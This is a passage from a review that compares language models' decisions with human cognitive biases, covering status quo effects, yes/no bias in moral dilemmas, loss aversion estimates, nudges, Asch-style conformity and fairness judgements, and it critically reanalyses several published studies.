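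Comparing choices of the same option gives a status quo effect of 52 points for the investment, 37 for the budget and 17 for the jobs. After the complex conversation, the effects were 59, 32 and 14 points. Pilli and Nallur's conclusion that mental load had little effect on status quo bias therefore still holds, but their evidence that models reproduced the bias does not. GPT-4.1's h was about 2.78 on the jobs problem. If the same formula produced that score, a model would also get it by always choosing the more prestigious job, whether or not it was the current one.

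A demanding conversation tires a person or fills their working memory, but for a model it is more text in the prompt, which can change the answer only through what it makes likely. When Pilli and Nallur replaced people's replies in the transcripts with random text, the models predicted individual choices almost as well. The models had evidently relied on the problem and the chatbot's questions, and hardly at all on the person's replies. The two papers' results conflict on which part of the conversation mattered. In the first paper, the memory task alone brought GPT-4.1 mini closest to the human pattern, while in the companion paper GPT-4.1 came closer with the arithmetic alone than with the memory task alone. These findings are consistent with a model that has learned which options people tend to choose in familiar problems, without reproducing the process that makes people choose them. Pilli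 and Nallur acknowledge this possibility, since descriptions of such problems are widespread. A firmer test would need an effect of cognitive load that many more people reliably show.

### Moral dilemmas and the answer "no"

In moral dilemmas, models have shown an exaggerated human bias and another bias that people lack. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models either imitated people's decisions or gave advice. The models were more altruistic than the participants when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, when the greater good required breaking a moral rule.

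In their second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the question but kept the physical action the same. For example, a question can ask whether to do something or whether to refrain from it, so that "no" means inaction in one version and action in the other. The wording did not sway people's decisions, but every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no". According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models again showed both biases in a further study of more everyday dilemmas, while people showed neither.

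A bias towards inaction is easily confused with a bias towards the word "no". If every dilemma asks "Should you act?", a model with either bias will answer "no". Asking "Should you refrain from acting?" as well separates them, because a model that favours inaction will answer "yes" to this question, while one that favours the word "no" will still answer "no".

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, took this further with ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families and 20 dilemmas. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses an action when "yes" means endorsing it, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then:

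stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull of the answer = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". Then p₊ is 0.2 and p₋ is 0.8, so the stance is 0 and the pull is −0.6. The model's answers show no overall leaning for or against the action, but a researcher who asked only the first question would report 80% disapproval.

Huang also varied which answer came first and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a total bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, with −0.70 from the word "no" and −0.21 from the order of the answers. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a total bias of only −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary test with reversed questions. But with neutral labels, it strongly tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (0.42). This looks a little like acquiescence, the human tendency to agree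 with survey statements, though Huang did not compare the model with people.

Reasoning sometimes helped. It moved Sonnet 4.5's total pull 0.70 closer to zero and roughly halved Luna's preference for affirming. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it removed the effect of order but not the pull of the word. The pulls were largest in dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, so a susceptible model can look consistent on a test of easy questions.

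Huang's most useful remedy was to let the model state its decision in its own words and have another model classify the answer. Models chose a course of action in 97.5% of their replies, and when they did, classifiers from two different companies always agreed on which one. These decisions also correlated well with separate ratings of how acceptable each action was (median correlation 0.87).

### Mistaking a wording effect for a human bias

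A framing effect depends on what the wording means to people, as when a choice is described in terms of lives saved instead of lives lost. A model's answers also change with features of the prompt that carry no such meaning. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) distinguishes position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in the list, from selection bias, a preference for a label such as "A". People show order effects in surveys too, but a model's may be much stronger or in the opposite direction.

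In the disease problem, position bias alone could create a false framing effect. Suppose a model ignores the wording and picks the first option 70% of the time. If the sure programme comes first in the lives-saved version and second in the deaths version, the model will choose it 70% of the time in the first version and 30% in the second. This 40-point gap looks like a slightly weaker version of the human result. Putting the sure programme first in both versions removes the false effect, but a strong enough bias towards the first option can then hide a real one. Chandramouli and Gernand randomised the order of the options, so this kind of false effect can't explain the gaps they found.

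Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that this kind of error had affected published work. Models' moral judgements changed when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier claims about how far models agree with people could not be upheld.

Wording effects can be misinterpreted even in studies designed to measure them. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, to classify legal texts. One version of the question offered two options, such as "valid" and "void", while others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". In English, replacing the two options with the yes-or-no question raised the number of answers against the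 first option by 31% to 203%. Braun concluded that models lean towards "no" regardless of what that answer means, whereas people lean towards agreeing. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

Braun's counts support a different reading, that most of the models leaned towards "yes", as people do. A consistent model that says "yes" to "Do you agree?" should say "no" to "Do you disagree?", so it should say "yes" half the time over both questions. In English, GPT-4o said "yes" 49% of the time and the other four models between 60% and 65%. Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing "no" answers to the "disagree" question with "void" answers in the original version, but "no, I don't disagree" means "valid". The change in answers between the original version and the plain yes-or-no question may also have another cause. The original always listed "valid" first, so a preference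 for the first option could have inflated the share of "valid" answers, and the yes-or-no question had no such list. Cheung and colleagues' evidence for a lean towards "no" is stronger because it comes from rewordings of the same decision that people also answered.

### The same question in another language

Translation is a larger change of wording that should leave a problem's logic intact. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, gave three short problems in English, Hebrew and Russian to 169 people and to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of the problems tested the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) and the third tested confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports a rule), but none tested framing.

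In the confirmation bias task, participants had to decide which passengers an airline agent should check to enforce a rule about passports. GPT-4o answered correctly in 84% of runs in English (49 of 58) and 88% in Hebrew (51 of 58), but only 45% in Russian (24 of 53). Claude and Gemini were right at least 94% of the time in every language. People did far worse than those two models, with 19% correct in English, 29% in Hebrew and 49% in Russian. GPT-4o came closest to people in Russian because it made more mistakes in that language, so the similar scores are little evidence that it reasons like a Russian speaker.

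Another problem asked whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word. The correct answer is "no" in English and "yes" in Russian. GPT-4o was right 3.5% of the time in English and 92.5% in Russian. A preference for "yes" in both languages would produce both scores, so the gap does not necessarily show better judgement in Russian. People were mostly wrong in both languages, answering correctly 28% of the time in English and 19% in Russian.

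The human groups were small, and each person chose which language to answer in, so differences between the groups may reflect who took part. An earlier study that Grander and colleagues cite did include framing, in English, Italian and Spanish. GPT-3.5's performance on the study's bias tests differed significantly between the three languages, but that model is now several generations old. A framing effect measured in English may have a different size, or even a different direction, when a company runs the simulation in another language.

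## Loss aversion and choices under risk

Tversky and Kahneman explained framing effects with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and pay little attention to the total wealth it leaves them with. The wording of the disease problem shifts that point, so the sure programme counts as a gain of 200 lives when the reference point is 600 deaths, and as a loss of 400 when it is no deaths. Researchers also use the theory's formula to estimate loss aversion (λ) in both people and language models.

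### Value and probability

Prospect theory replaces an amount of money x with its subjective value v(x):

v(x) = x^α for a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss

When α and β are below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated both at 0.88 and λ at 2.25. With those numbers, a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 a value of about −129.

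People also treat probabilities as if they were different from the stated ones. A common formula for the weight they give to a probability p is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.65, a typical human value, a 5% chance counts as about 12%, a 50% chance as 44% and a 95% chance as 82%. These weights replace the probabilities in the expected utility calculation. Overweighting small chances helps explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

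Kahneman and Tversky demonstrated the effect of the reference point in 1979 with two problems about a bonus, using amounts in Israeli pounds. One group imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between a further 500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further 1,000. In this group, 84% took the sure 500. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. In this group, 69% took the gamble. Yet both groups faced the same choice in final amounts, between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

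The formulas reproduce both majority choices. A sure gain of 500 has a value of about 237, while a 50% chance of 1,000 has a value of 0.44 × 437, or about 192, so the sure gain is better. For losses, the sure option has a value of −237λ and the gamble −192λ, so the gamble is less bad whatever λ is. These problems therefore show that the reference point matters, but they can't measure loss aversion.

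### Estimating λ

Measuring λ takes gambles that combine a gain and a loss. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), which tested whether models copy the loss aversion reported in a paper they have been shown, used a simple method. The model sees a series of coin tosses that all pay $6 on heads but cost different amounts on tails. Suppose it accepts a toss that costs $4 and refuses one that costs $5. Its limit lies somewhere between the two, so λ lies between 6/5 and 6/4, and the estimate is the average:

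λ ≈ (6/4 + 6/5) / 2 = 1.35

The probability weights cancel because heads and tails are equally likely. But the method assumes value is proportional to money. The same two answers give a λ of about 1.30 if α and β are both 0.88, and about 1.11 if both are 0.34. Two studies can therefore report different values of λ for identical choices.

Some sets of choices can't identify λ. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 Americans on gambles that offered only gains or only losses. With losses only, a high λ and a very consistent chooser look the same, because both enlarge the differences between options. When Ge and colleagues fitted the standard formula anyway, λ for several reasoning models reached 1,000, the highest value they had allowed. They based their main analysis on a version of the formula without λ.

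Loss aversion is also hard to measure in a model that calculates perfectly. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 decide whether to buy stocks that were equally likely to rise or fall by stated percentages. In most conditions, the models bought almost every time the possible rise was larger than the possible fall, and never when the two were equal. Any loss-aversion coefficient (λ) slightly above 1 would produce those choices. The fitted value of 1.106 is therefore weak evidence of how the models weigh losses, and Marks and Vollberg warn readers not to interpret it.

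### How loss-averse people are

The figure of 2.25 came from a study of 25 graduate students. Meta-analyses have since pooled many studies, but their estimates differ. Brown and colleagues put the average λ at 1.96, while Walasek and colleagues put it at 1.31. Yechiam and Zeif find only 1.07 for symmetric lotteries, in which possible gains and losses are of similar size.

The choice of lotteries can affect the estimate of λ because people may judge each offer against the others. If a study offers coin tosses with gains spread evenly up to $40 and losses up to $20, a participant who accepts the better half will appear to have a λ of about 2, because the gain is more than twice the loss in half of the tosses. If gains and losses both run up to $20, accepting the better half gives a λ of about 1.

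This dispute undermines any claim about whether a model's λ is human-like. Yee and Sharma (2026), in *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, measured a λ of 1.12 for GPT-4o mini, 1.18 for GPT-4o, 1.46 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 1.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took 2.25 as the human value and counted anything within 20% of it as a strong match. Only Gemini matches by that rule, whether the human value is 2.25 or Brown and colleagues' 1.96. If the human value is 1.31, the other three models match and Gemini doesn't. If it is 1.07, only the two GPT models match. Yee and Sharma conclude that models show less bias than people on most measures, but for loss aversion that conclusion depends on the benchmark they chose.

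An average also hides how much people differ. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared models with a human sample whose loss-aversion coefficient, λ, had a mean of 3.47 and a standard deviation of 3.92. A model that matched the mean could still resemble few of the people in the sample.

### What the models choose

The most recent measurements come from Marks and Vollberg, who tested nine assistant models in June 2026. The models chose between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble, with stakes of £0.20 to £12. The prompt called the model a study participant and asked which option it would prefer, without describing any particular person. The results therefore show the models' default choices, which may differ from their choices with a persona prompt.

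The table gives each model's λ and the smallest gain for which it would accept an even chance of winning that gain or losing £5. This gain is calculated from the fitted value function, including its curvature.

| | λ | Gain needed against a £5 loss |
|---|---|---|
| People, 1992 estimate | 2.25 | £12.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £8.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £5.50 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £5.20 |
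| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £5.30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £5.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £5.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | £5.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £5.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | £2.50 |

Claude has a higher λ than Gemini but would accept a slightly smaller gain, because Gemini's value function is much more curved. Ranking models by λ alone would therefore be misleading. The two extreme rows are the least informative, because Llama 4 Maverick's choices did not fit prospect theory well and GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles that were worse on average than the sure option.

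Most of the newer models came close to choosing by average payoff. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano took at least 94% of the gambles that were better on average and at most 10% of those that were worse. When the two options were equal on average, they usually took the sure one, which helps to push λ slightly above 1. These models evidently weren't just accepting the better half of the mixed gambles, because the gains ranged from half the loss to three times the loss, and that habit would have produced a λ well above 1.

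Context still had some effect. Using a slightly different fit, Marks and Vollberg found that Kimi's λ was 1.07 when they presented each gamble separately, 1.18 when Kimi's earlier answers were also in context, and 1.28 when they presented all the gambles in one list.

Ge and colleagues also found that reasoning models choose largely by average payoff. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff, while those of ordinary conversational models correlated below 0.5. But the conversational models didn't match people well either. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the human choices, with a correlation of only 0.42. Ge and colleagues used three basic pairs of gambles, and probably picked ones where people's choices depart especially far from what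 the average payoff favors, so the gap between models and people may be smaller on other gambles. For coin tosses that mix gains and losses, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a λ of about 1 for the reasoning versions of Qwen3 under neutral conditions.

Older models varied far more. Jia and colleagues gave three models lists of paired lotteries, 300 times each, and calculated λ from where the model switched from one lottery to the other in each list. λ averaged 1.48 for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.33 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 6.32 for Claude 3 Opus. When the prompt also gave an age, sex, education, marital status and place of residence, Claude's λ fell to between 2.2 and 2.6 and Gemini's rose to between 2.7 and 2.9, though none of these details concerned losses. With more detailed personas, Claude made more cautious choices when playing a gay or disabled person. Jia and colleagues note that human studies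 may show no such difference for sexual minorities, so a researcher using Claude to simulate people could mistake a stereotype for a real effect.

Asking models how losses feel can give a different result from offering them gambles. Marks and Vollberg also had the models rate how winning or losing various amounts would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When each amount came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses, and the ninth did so for amounts above about £2. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −25. People in a similar study had rated gains and losses about equally strongly. A base model, Llama 3.1 405B, also rated gains more strongly, so post-training is probably not the only cause.

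The imbalance disappeared when the models rated all the amounts in one list. GPT-5 nano's ratings rose almost in proportion to the money and were alike for gains and losses. Kimi K2.5's ratings also became nearly proportional, but were now slightly stronger for losses. Choosing between options always involves a comparison, which may be why the same imbalance did not appear in the gambles. A company that asks simulated customers to rate a price rise and a discount in separate prompts could therefore conclude that the discount matters more, but get the opposite result if it presents them together.

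### When the prompt supplies the bias

Yee and Sharma's values of 1.12 to 1.90 were not the models' default either, because their baseline prompt described a rational investor who decides by expected values and updates beliefs correctly. Such an investor should have a λ near 1, so part of the "rationality bias" they report may result from the models following the prompt.

Other prompts described investors with particular biases. When the investor focused on protecting capital and found losses especially painful, λ rose to 2.10 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.85 for GPT-4o and 3.00 for GPT-4o mini. When the investor valued the wisdom of crowds, GPT-4o mini followed a majority 90% of the time, up from 58%.

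These results show that a model can turn a description of a loss-averse person into loss-averse choices. They are not evidence of whether, or how strongly, people are loss-averse, because Yee and Sharma put the loss aversion into the prompt. If they had described an investor who barely notices losses and got a low λ, they would have learned equally little about real investors.

Yee and Sharma would accept much of this. They present models as measuring instruments that researchers can set to a chosen level of bias, and say that models cannot replace human participants. Economists have long built simulated markets from traders with assumed biases, and a language model could play such a trader. But a few lines of code can apply a λ of 2.25 exactly, with very little computation. A language model adds something only if its profile also leads to realistic behaviour that was not described in the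 prompt.

The disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, offers such a test. A common explanation combines prospect theory with the idea that investors judge each share separately, taking the purchase price as the reference point. An investor with a share below that price is in the position of the group that faced a loss in the bonus problems, and gambles on a recovery. Yee and Sharma measured the effect as a ratio:

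disposition ratio = P(sell a winner) / P(sell a loser)

A ratio of 1 means no preference between selling winners and selling losers, and Yee and Sharma take 1.6 as the human value. With the rational profile, the models' ratios ranged from 0.00 to 0.12. Ratios this low indicate a strong effect in the opposite direction, though Yee and Sharma describe them as a near-zero disposition effect. Both GPT models had a ratio of 0.06, which means they were about 17 times as likely to sell a loser as a winner. Perhaps the models were following the familiar advice to cut one's losses.

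The biased profiles raised the disposition ratio to 0.21 at most, nowhere near 1, let alone 1.6. Investors whom the prompt had made at least as loss-averse as the textbook human still sold their losers and kept their winners. Yee and Sharma point out that λ and the ratio were positively correlated (0.42), as prospect theory would predict. However, they calculated the correlation across all the profiles together, so a profile that affected both tasks could have produced it by itself.

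Yee and Sharma offer a simulated market as further support. Real share prices tend to continue in the same direction for some months and later partly reverse. Yee and Sharma measured how far GPT-4o mini predicted price changes would continue when told in its profile that trends persist. The result was 0.88, compared with about 0.60 for people. They then put each number into equations describing the traders. The correlation between returns in nearby months was 0.18 with the model's number and 0.12 with the human one. Real American shares had a correlation of 0.14, so the human number gave a slightly closer match. No language model traded in this market, and the equations would have produced momentum from any sufficiently large number, whatever its source.

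A profile tuned to match one human result can be evidence about people if it also predicts a result that was not used in the tuning. The loss-averse profile was tested this way on the disposition effect and did not predict it.

### Repeated gambles and learning from results

Many people who refuse a single favourable gamble will accept a series of them. For example, suppose a coin toss pays 2,000 yuan on heads and costs 500 on tails. One toss loses money half the time, but five tosses lose money overall only if all come up tails, which happens about 3% of the time. In *Large language models capable of distinguishing between single and repeated gambles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on this gamble and eight others with different odds, all worth 750 yuan on average. Their regression implies that GPT-3.5 accepted about 87% of single gambles and 92% of repeated ones.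 For GPT-4, the figures were about 74% and 87%.

The direction matches the human pattern, but these gambles are a weak test of loss aversion. In each, the average gain is four times the average loss, so on the simple estimate only someone with a λ above 4 would refuse. Something else probably caused GPT-4's refusals, such as general risk aversion. The gambles also closely follow a well-known experiment from 1992, and both models are now several generations old.

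The gambles so far came with stated odds. When people learn the odds from results instead, they tend to give rare events too little weight, the reverse of what prospect theory's formula implies. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, compared 110 people with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on this kind of learning. Each person or simulated participant chose between the same two options 100 times without being told the odds, and saw after every choice what both options had paid.

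In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the risky one gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. The risky option loses 0.1 points on average, yet people chose it 71% of the time. The models chose it between 74% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how the prompt presented past results. In a second task with the signs reversed, a rare gain of 10 points made the risky option better on average, but people chose it only 28% of the time. The models chose it between 14% and 49% of the time, so judged by these averages, they shared the human bias.

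The order of the choices showed that the models had reached this result differently from people. On average, the models chose whichever option had paid more in the previous round 78% to 91% of the time, compared with 67% for people. Someone who always followed that rule would choose the risky option in 90% of rounds in the first task, because that option pays more 90% of the time. GPT-4o mini did exactly that when each prompt listed the full history, although it could have used that history to work out which option had the better average.

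People who had just avoided the risky option were more likely to switch to it if it had lost 10 points than if it had produced an ordinary gain (58% against 48%). A rare event influenced their choices least three rounds after it happened, then began to influence them more again, as if they expected another. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to a search for patterns. The models showed neither effect. They avoided the risky option immediately after a large loss, but one round later the loss had almost no influence on their choices.

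Simulated customers could therefore match real ones on average but still get the timing wrong. A company using these models to estimate how soon customers return after a bad delivery would have concluded that customers come back almost at once.

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were small, cheap models from 2024, and newer ones may use past results better. Ge and colleagues showed models 20 or 100 past outcomes instead of stating the odds. This greatly changed the choices of conversational models, but the reasoning models GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. The reasoning models don't put too much weight on the latest result, but they don't reproduce the human pattern either. When people saw past outcomes, their choices moved closer to the average-payoff rule, while every leading model's choices moved further from it.

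## Social norms, conformity and fairness

Unlike gambles, many of the decisions that researchers want to simulate depend on what other people do or think. Studies of social norms in language models measure four abilities, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another. In the hotel towel example, a model may correctly predict that people approve of reusing towels. When it answers as a guest, it may say that it would reuse its own because that is the approved answer. It may change its answer after reading that 75% of guests reuse theirs, or give an answer it would otherwise reject because several other participants have just given it.

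### Predicting what people approve of

Models are very good at estimating which behaviour people find appropriate. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Four models from 2025 then estimated the average rating of each scenario.

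The mean absolute error, the average distance between an estimate and the human average, was 0.68 points for GPT-4.5, 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.5 came closer to the human averages than any of the 555 participants, and even Claude Sonnet 4 came closer than 98% of them.

The comparison favoured the models because they estimated the average rating, while people gave their own ratings. About 40 people rated each scenario, and the typical standard error of 0.32 implies that their ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a person who knew every average but reported a personal view would miss by about 1.6 points. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is itself a person's estimate of a shared standard. That is partly true, but a fairer test would ask people to guess the average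 too. The models' absolute errors are still impressive, since uncertainty in the human averages would give even a perfect predictor an error of roughly 0.25.

The models also shared some mistakes. People rated reading in church at 6.43, probably because they thought of hymn books and scripture. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and Claude Sonnet 4's estimate was even lower. All four models underrated mumbling at the movies and overrated kissing there. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so averaging several models would remove only some of the error.

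### Stating the norm where people break it

Learning a social norm can make a model simulate people less accurately if it gives the approved answer when they would do something else. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias, and people show it too, for example when they overstate how often they vote. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) describes this bias in simulated survey respondents and cites a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues, in which models gave more socially desirable answers when the context suggested that someone was judging them.

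Post-training may strengthen this tendency, since it rewards replies that raters like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of people think one should return a lost wallet and 60% would actually return it. A model that always gives the approved answer will return every wallet. This is close to what people say they approve of, and perhaps to what they say they would do, because people exaggerate too. Comparing the simulation with survey answers could therefore make it look accurate, and the error would show only in a comparison with what people did with real wallets.

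Shapira and colleagues compared models' predictions with choices that people actually made in games. Even in games of many rounds, where base models did better overall, the post-trained versions predicted the first round better. The researchers conclude that post-training pushes a model towards behaviour that people endorse. Such behaviour predicts people's opening moves fairly well, but is a poor predictor of how they treat someone who has just cheated them.

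Changing the prompt did not remove the base version's advantage in the bargaining and negotiation games. The base version won 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked the model to predict what a human would do, and 100 of 106 when the prompt described a selfish player.

Social approval may not fully explain these results. In one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own move. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which most people would not approve of. "Normative" can mean what is rational in game theory or what society expects, and a model can lean towards game-theoretic choices without favouring socially expected ones.

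### Norm messages and nudges

Researchers can test a norm message directly by giving simulated participants a request with and without a line about what most people do, then comparing the effect with one observed in real life. The hotel studies are an unstable human benchmark because the message raised towel reuse in the American hotel but not in the German one.

Much of the related evidence concerns other nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave models a table of options and added a default, a suggestion or highlighted information. The models were much more susceptible to these nudges than people were. Prompting the models to reason step by step changed their choices, and examples of human choices could make them more human-like, but neither removed the excess sensitivity.

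*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested how defaults, or pre-filled choices, affect language models in two games that set individual interests against those of the group. The wording of the line that announced the default mattered more than which model was answering, and a trivial rephrasing could turn a weak effect into a strong one. A test with one wording therefore can't establish how susceptible a model is to defaults.

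Horton and colleagues studied a similar effect, status quo bias, with a problem that William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave to people in 1988. In the problem, a safety commission divides its budget between cars and highways. Horton and colleagues created 24 simulated participants with different views on road safety and presented each of four possible divisions in turn as the status quo.

All five models, which are now old, favoured whichever division was already in place. If the four divisions were equally attractive, each would get 25% of the choices. According to the fitted coefficients, making one of them the status quo would raise its share to about 46% with GPT-4 and 31% with GPT-4o, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek in between.

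None of these nudges includes information about what other people do, so they are only indirect evidence about norm messages. Also, if social desirability leads nearly every simulated guest to promise to reuse towels, a message that 75% of guests do so can hardly raise the rate, just as in the German hotel. A company that tests such a message on simulated customers could wrongly conclude that the message is useless, so the company should first check how the customers behave without it.

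### Yielding to a majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but several actors in the room had already given the same wrong one. Participants went along with them in about 32% of these trials.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted this experiment for 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a new conversation, where seven invented participants all gave the same wrong answer. The tasks included a text version of the line test, science questions and logic puzzles. In some conditions, labels such as "Group Blue" or "Group Green" assigned the participants to the model's own group or a different one. The table compares how often the models and people adopted the wrong answer.

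| Source of the wrong answer | People | Models, answer only | Models, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants without group labels | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The participant's own group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Another group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

Like people, the models followed their own group more than the other one, but group membership affected them much less. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, conformed 40.8% of the time, which raised the models' first average from about 10.8% to 13.3%.

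An ally who gave the correct answer affected models and people differently. In Asch's experiments, one such ally cut conformity to about 5.5%. When a model's own group was wrong, an ally from the same group made almost no difference. An ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%, though the increase disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning. A researcher who used these models to study whistle-blowers or dissenting jurors could get the direction of an ally's effect wrong.

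The comparison with people is loose. Asch's participants spoke aloud in front of others, while the models mostly answered exam-style questions in text. The prompts also did not tell the models to answer as a person would, so the results reflect the models' own conformity rather than their ability to simulate human conformity. The models, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and 3, and Qwen2.5 families, are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

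Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six newer models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 and 4 generations. They had each model fill a blank in a sentence 100 times to find which words it preferred. In a sentence about the destruction of the rainforest, GPT-6 Luna most often chose "relentless". They then had each model choose among two main words and two fillers, first on its own and then after up to ten invented participants had all picked the main word it chose less often.

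With ten participants, the share of answers that matched the group rose by an average of 49 percentage points when both main words were ones that the model often wrote itself. Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest increase, at 33 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the largest, at 73. When the group chose a word that the model had never written, the share rose by an average of 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite, but did not rise if it gave the sentence a largely different meaning.

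Moving towards another suitable word can be reasonable, because other people's choices are evidence of which word fits best. Words with a different meaning are closer to Asch's obviously wrong lines, and the new models resisted those. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not run the test with people, so their results don't show whether the 49-point effect is larger or smaller than it would be in humans. The effect grew little between five and ten participants. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) presented an earlier benchmark, on which larger majorities could increase conformity.

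People conform for two main reasons: they think the others know something, or they want the others to accept them. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tried to isolate the second reason by having models vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room, a question with no correct answer. In the prompt, the model privately preferred one fruit and other people favoured the alternative. Four of six models switched more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot, but switched much more often when the prompt added that the vote would affect a later performance evaluation.

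This resembles human conformity, but it doesn't show that a model wants acceptance. The model may have learned from its training text that people conform when others are watching, or it may treat the mention of an evaluation as a hint about which answer the prompt's author wants. The first tendency would be useful in a simulated participant, but either would be a fault in a model that advises a committee.

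Models don't always side with the majority. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace conversation in which one source disagreed with three others about a figure. When the dissenter only stated a number, the models largely ignored it. When the dissenter also described a plausible method and gave statistics, Claude Opus 4.5 moved about two-thirds of the way from the majority's figure to the dissenter's. It moved almost as far when the statistics were impossible, even though it could identify the flaw when it saw the claim alone.

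### Fairness and cooperation

Horton and colleagues tested both whether language models would give up money to be fair and how they judge the fairness of others. To test judgment, they used a question that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had put to Canadians in 1986, about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of the Canadians called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 six political identities, from socialist to libertarian, and varied the new price from $16 to $100. Simulated participants on the left objected more than those on the right, and larger increases generally drew more objections.

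To check whether GPT-4 was repeating a famous example, Horton and colleagues had it write ten similar scenarios, such as a bakery raising its prices before a holiday, and ten meant to produce different answers. The political pattern appeared in both sets. It was weaker in translations into ten languages, where conservatives answered much like moderates. The new scenarios are a weaker check than they appear because GPT-4 wrote them itself.

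The political differences also lack a human benchmark, since the 1986 study did not report its respondents' politics. Left-leaning simulated participants always called the original price rise unfair. A researcher could therefore match the 82% by choosing the right mixture of left and right, without learning anything about Canadians. In about half of the combinations of politics and price, all 100 answers were identical, and real socialists or libertarians would be unlikely to agree so completely.

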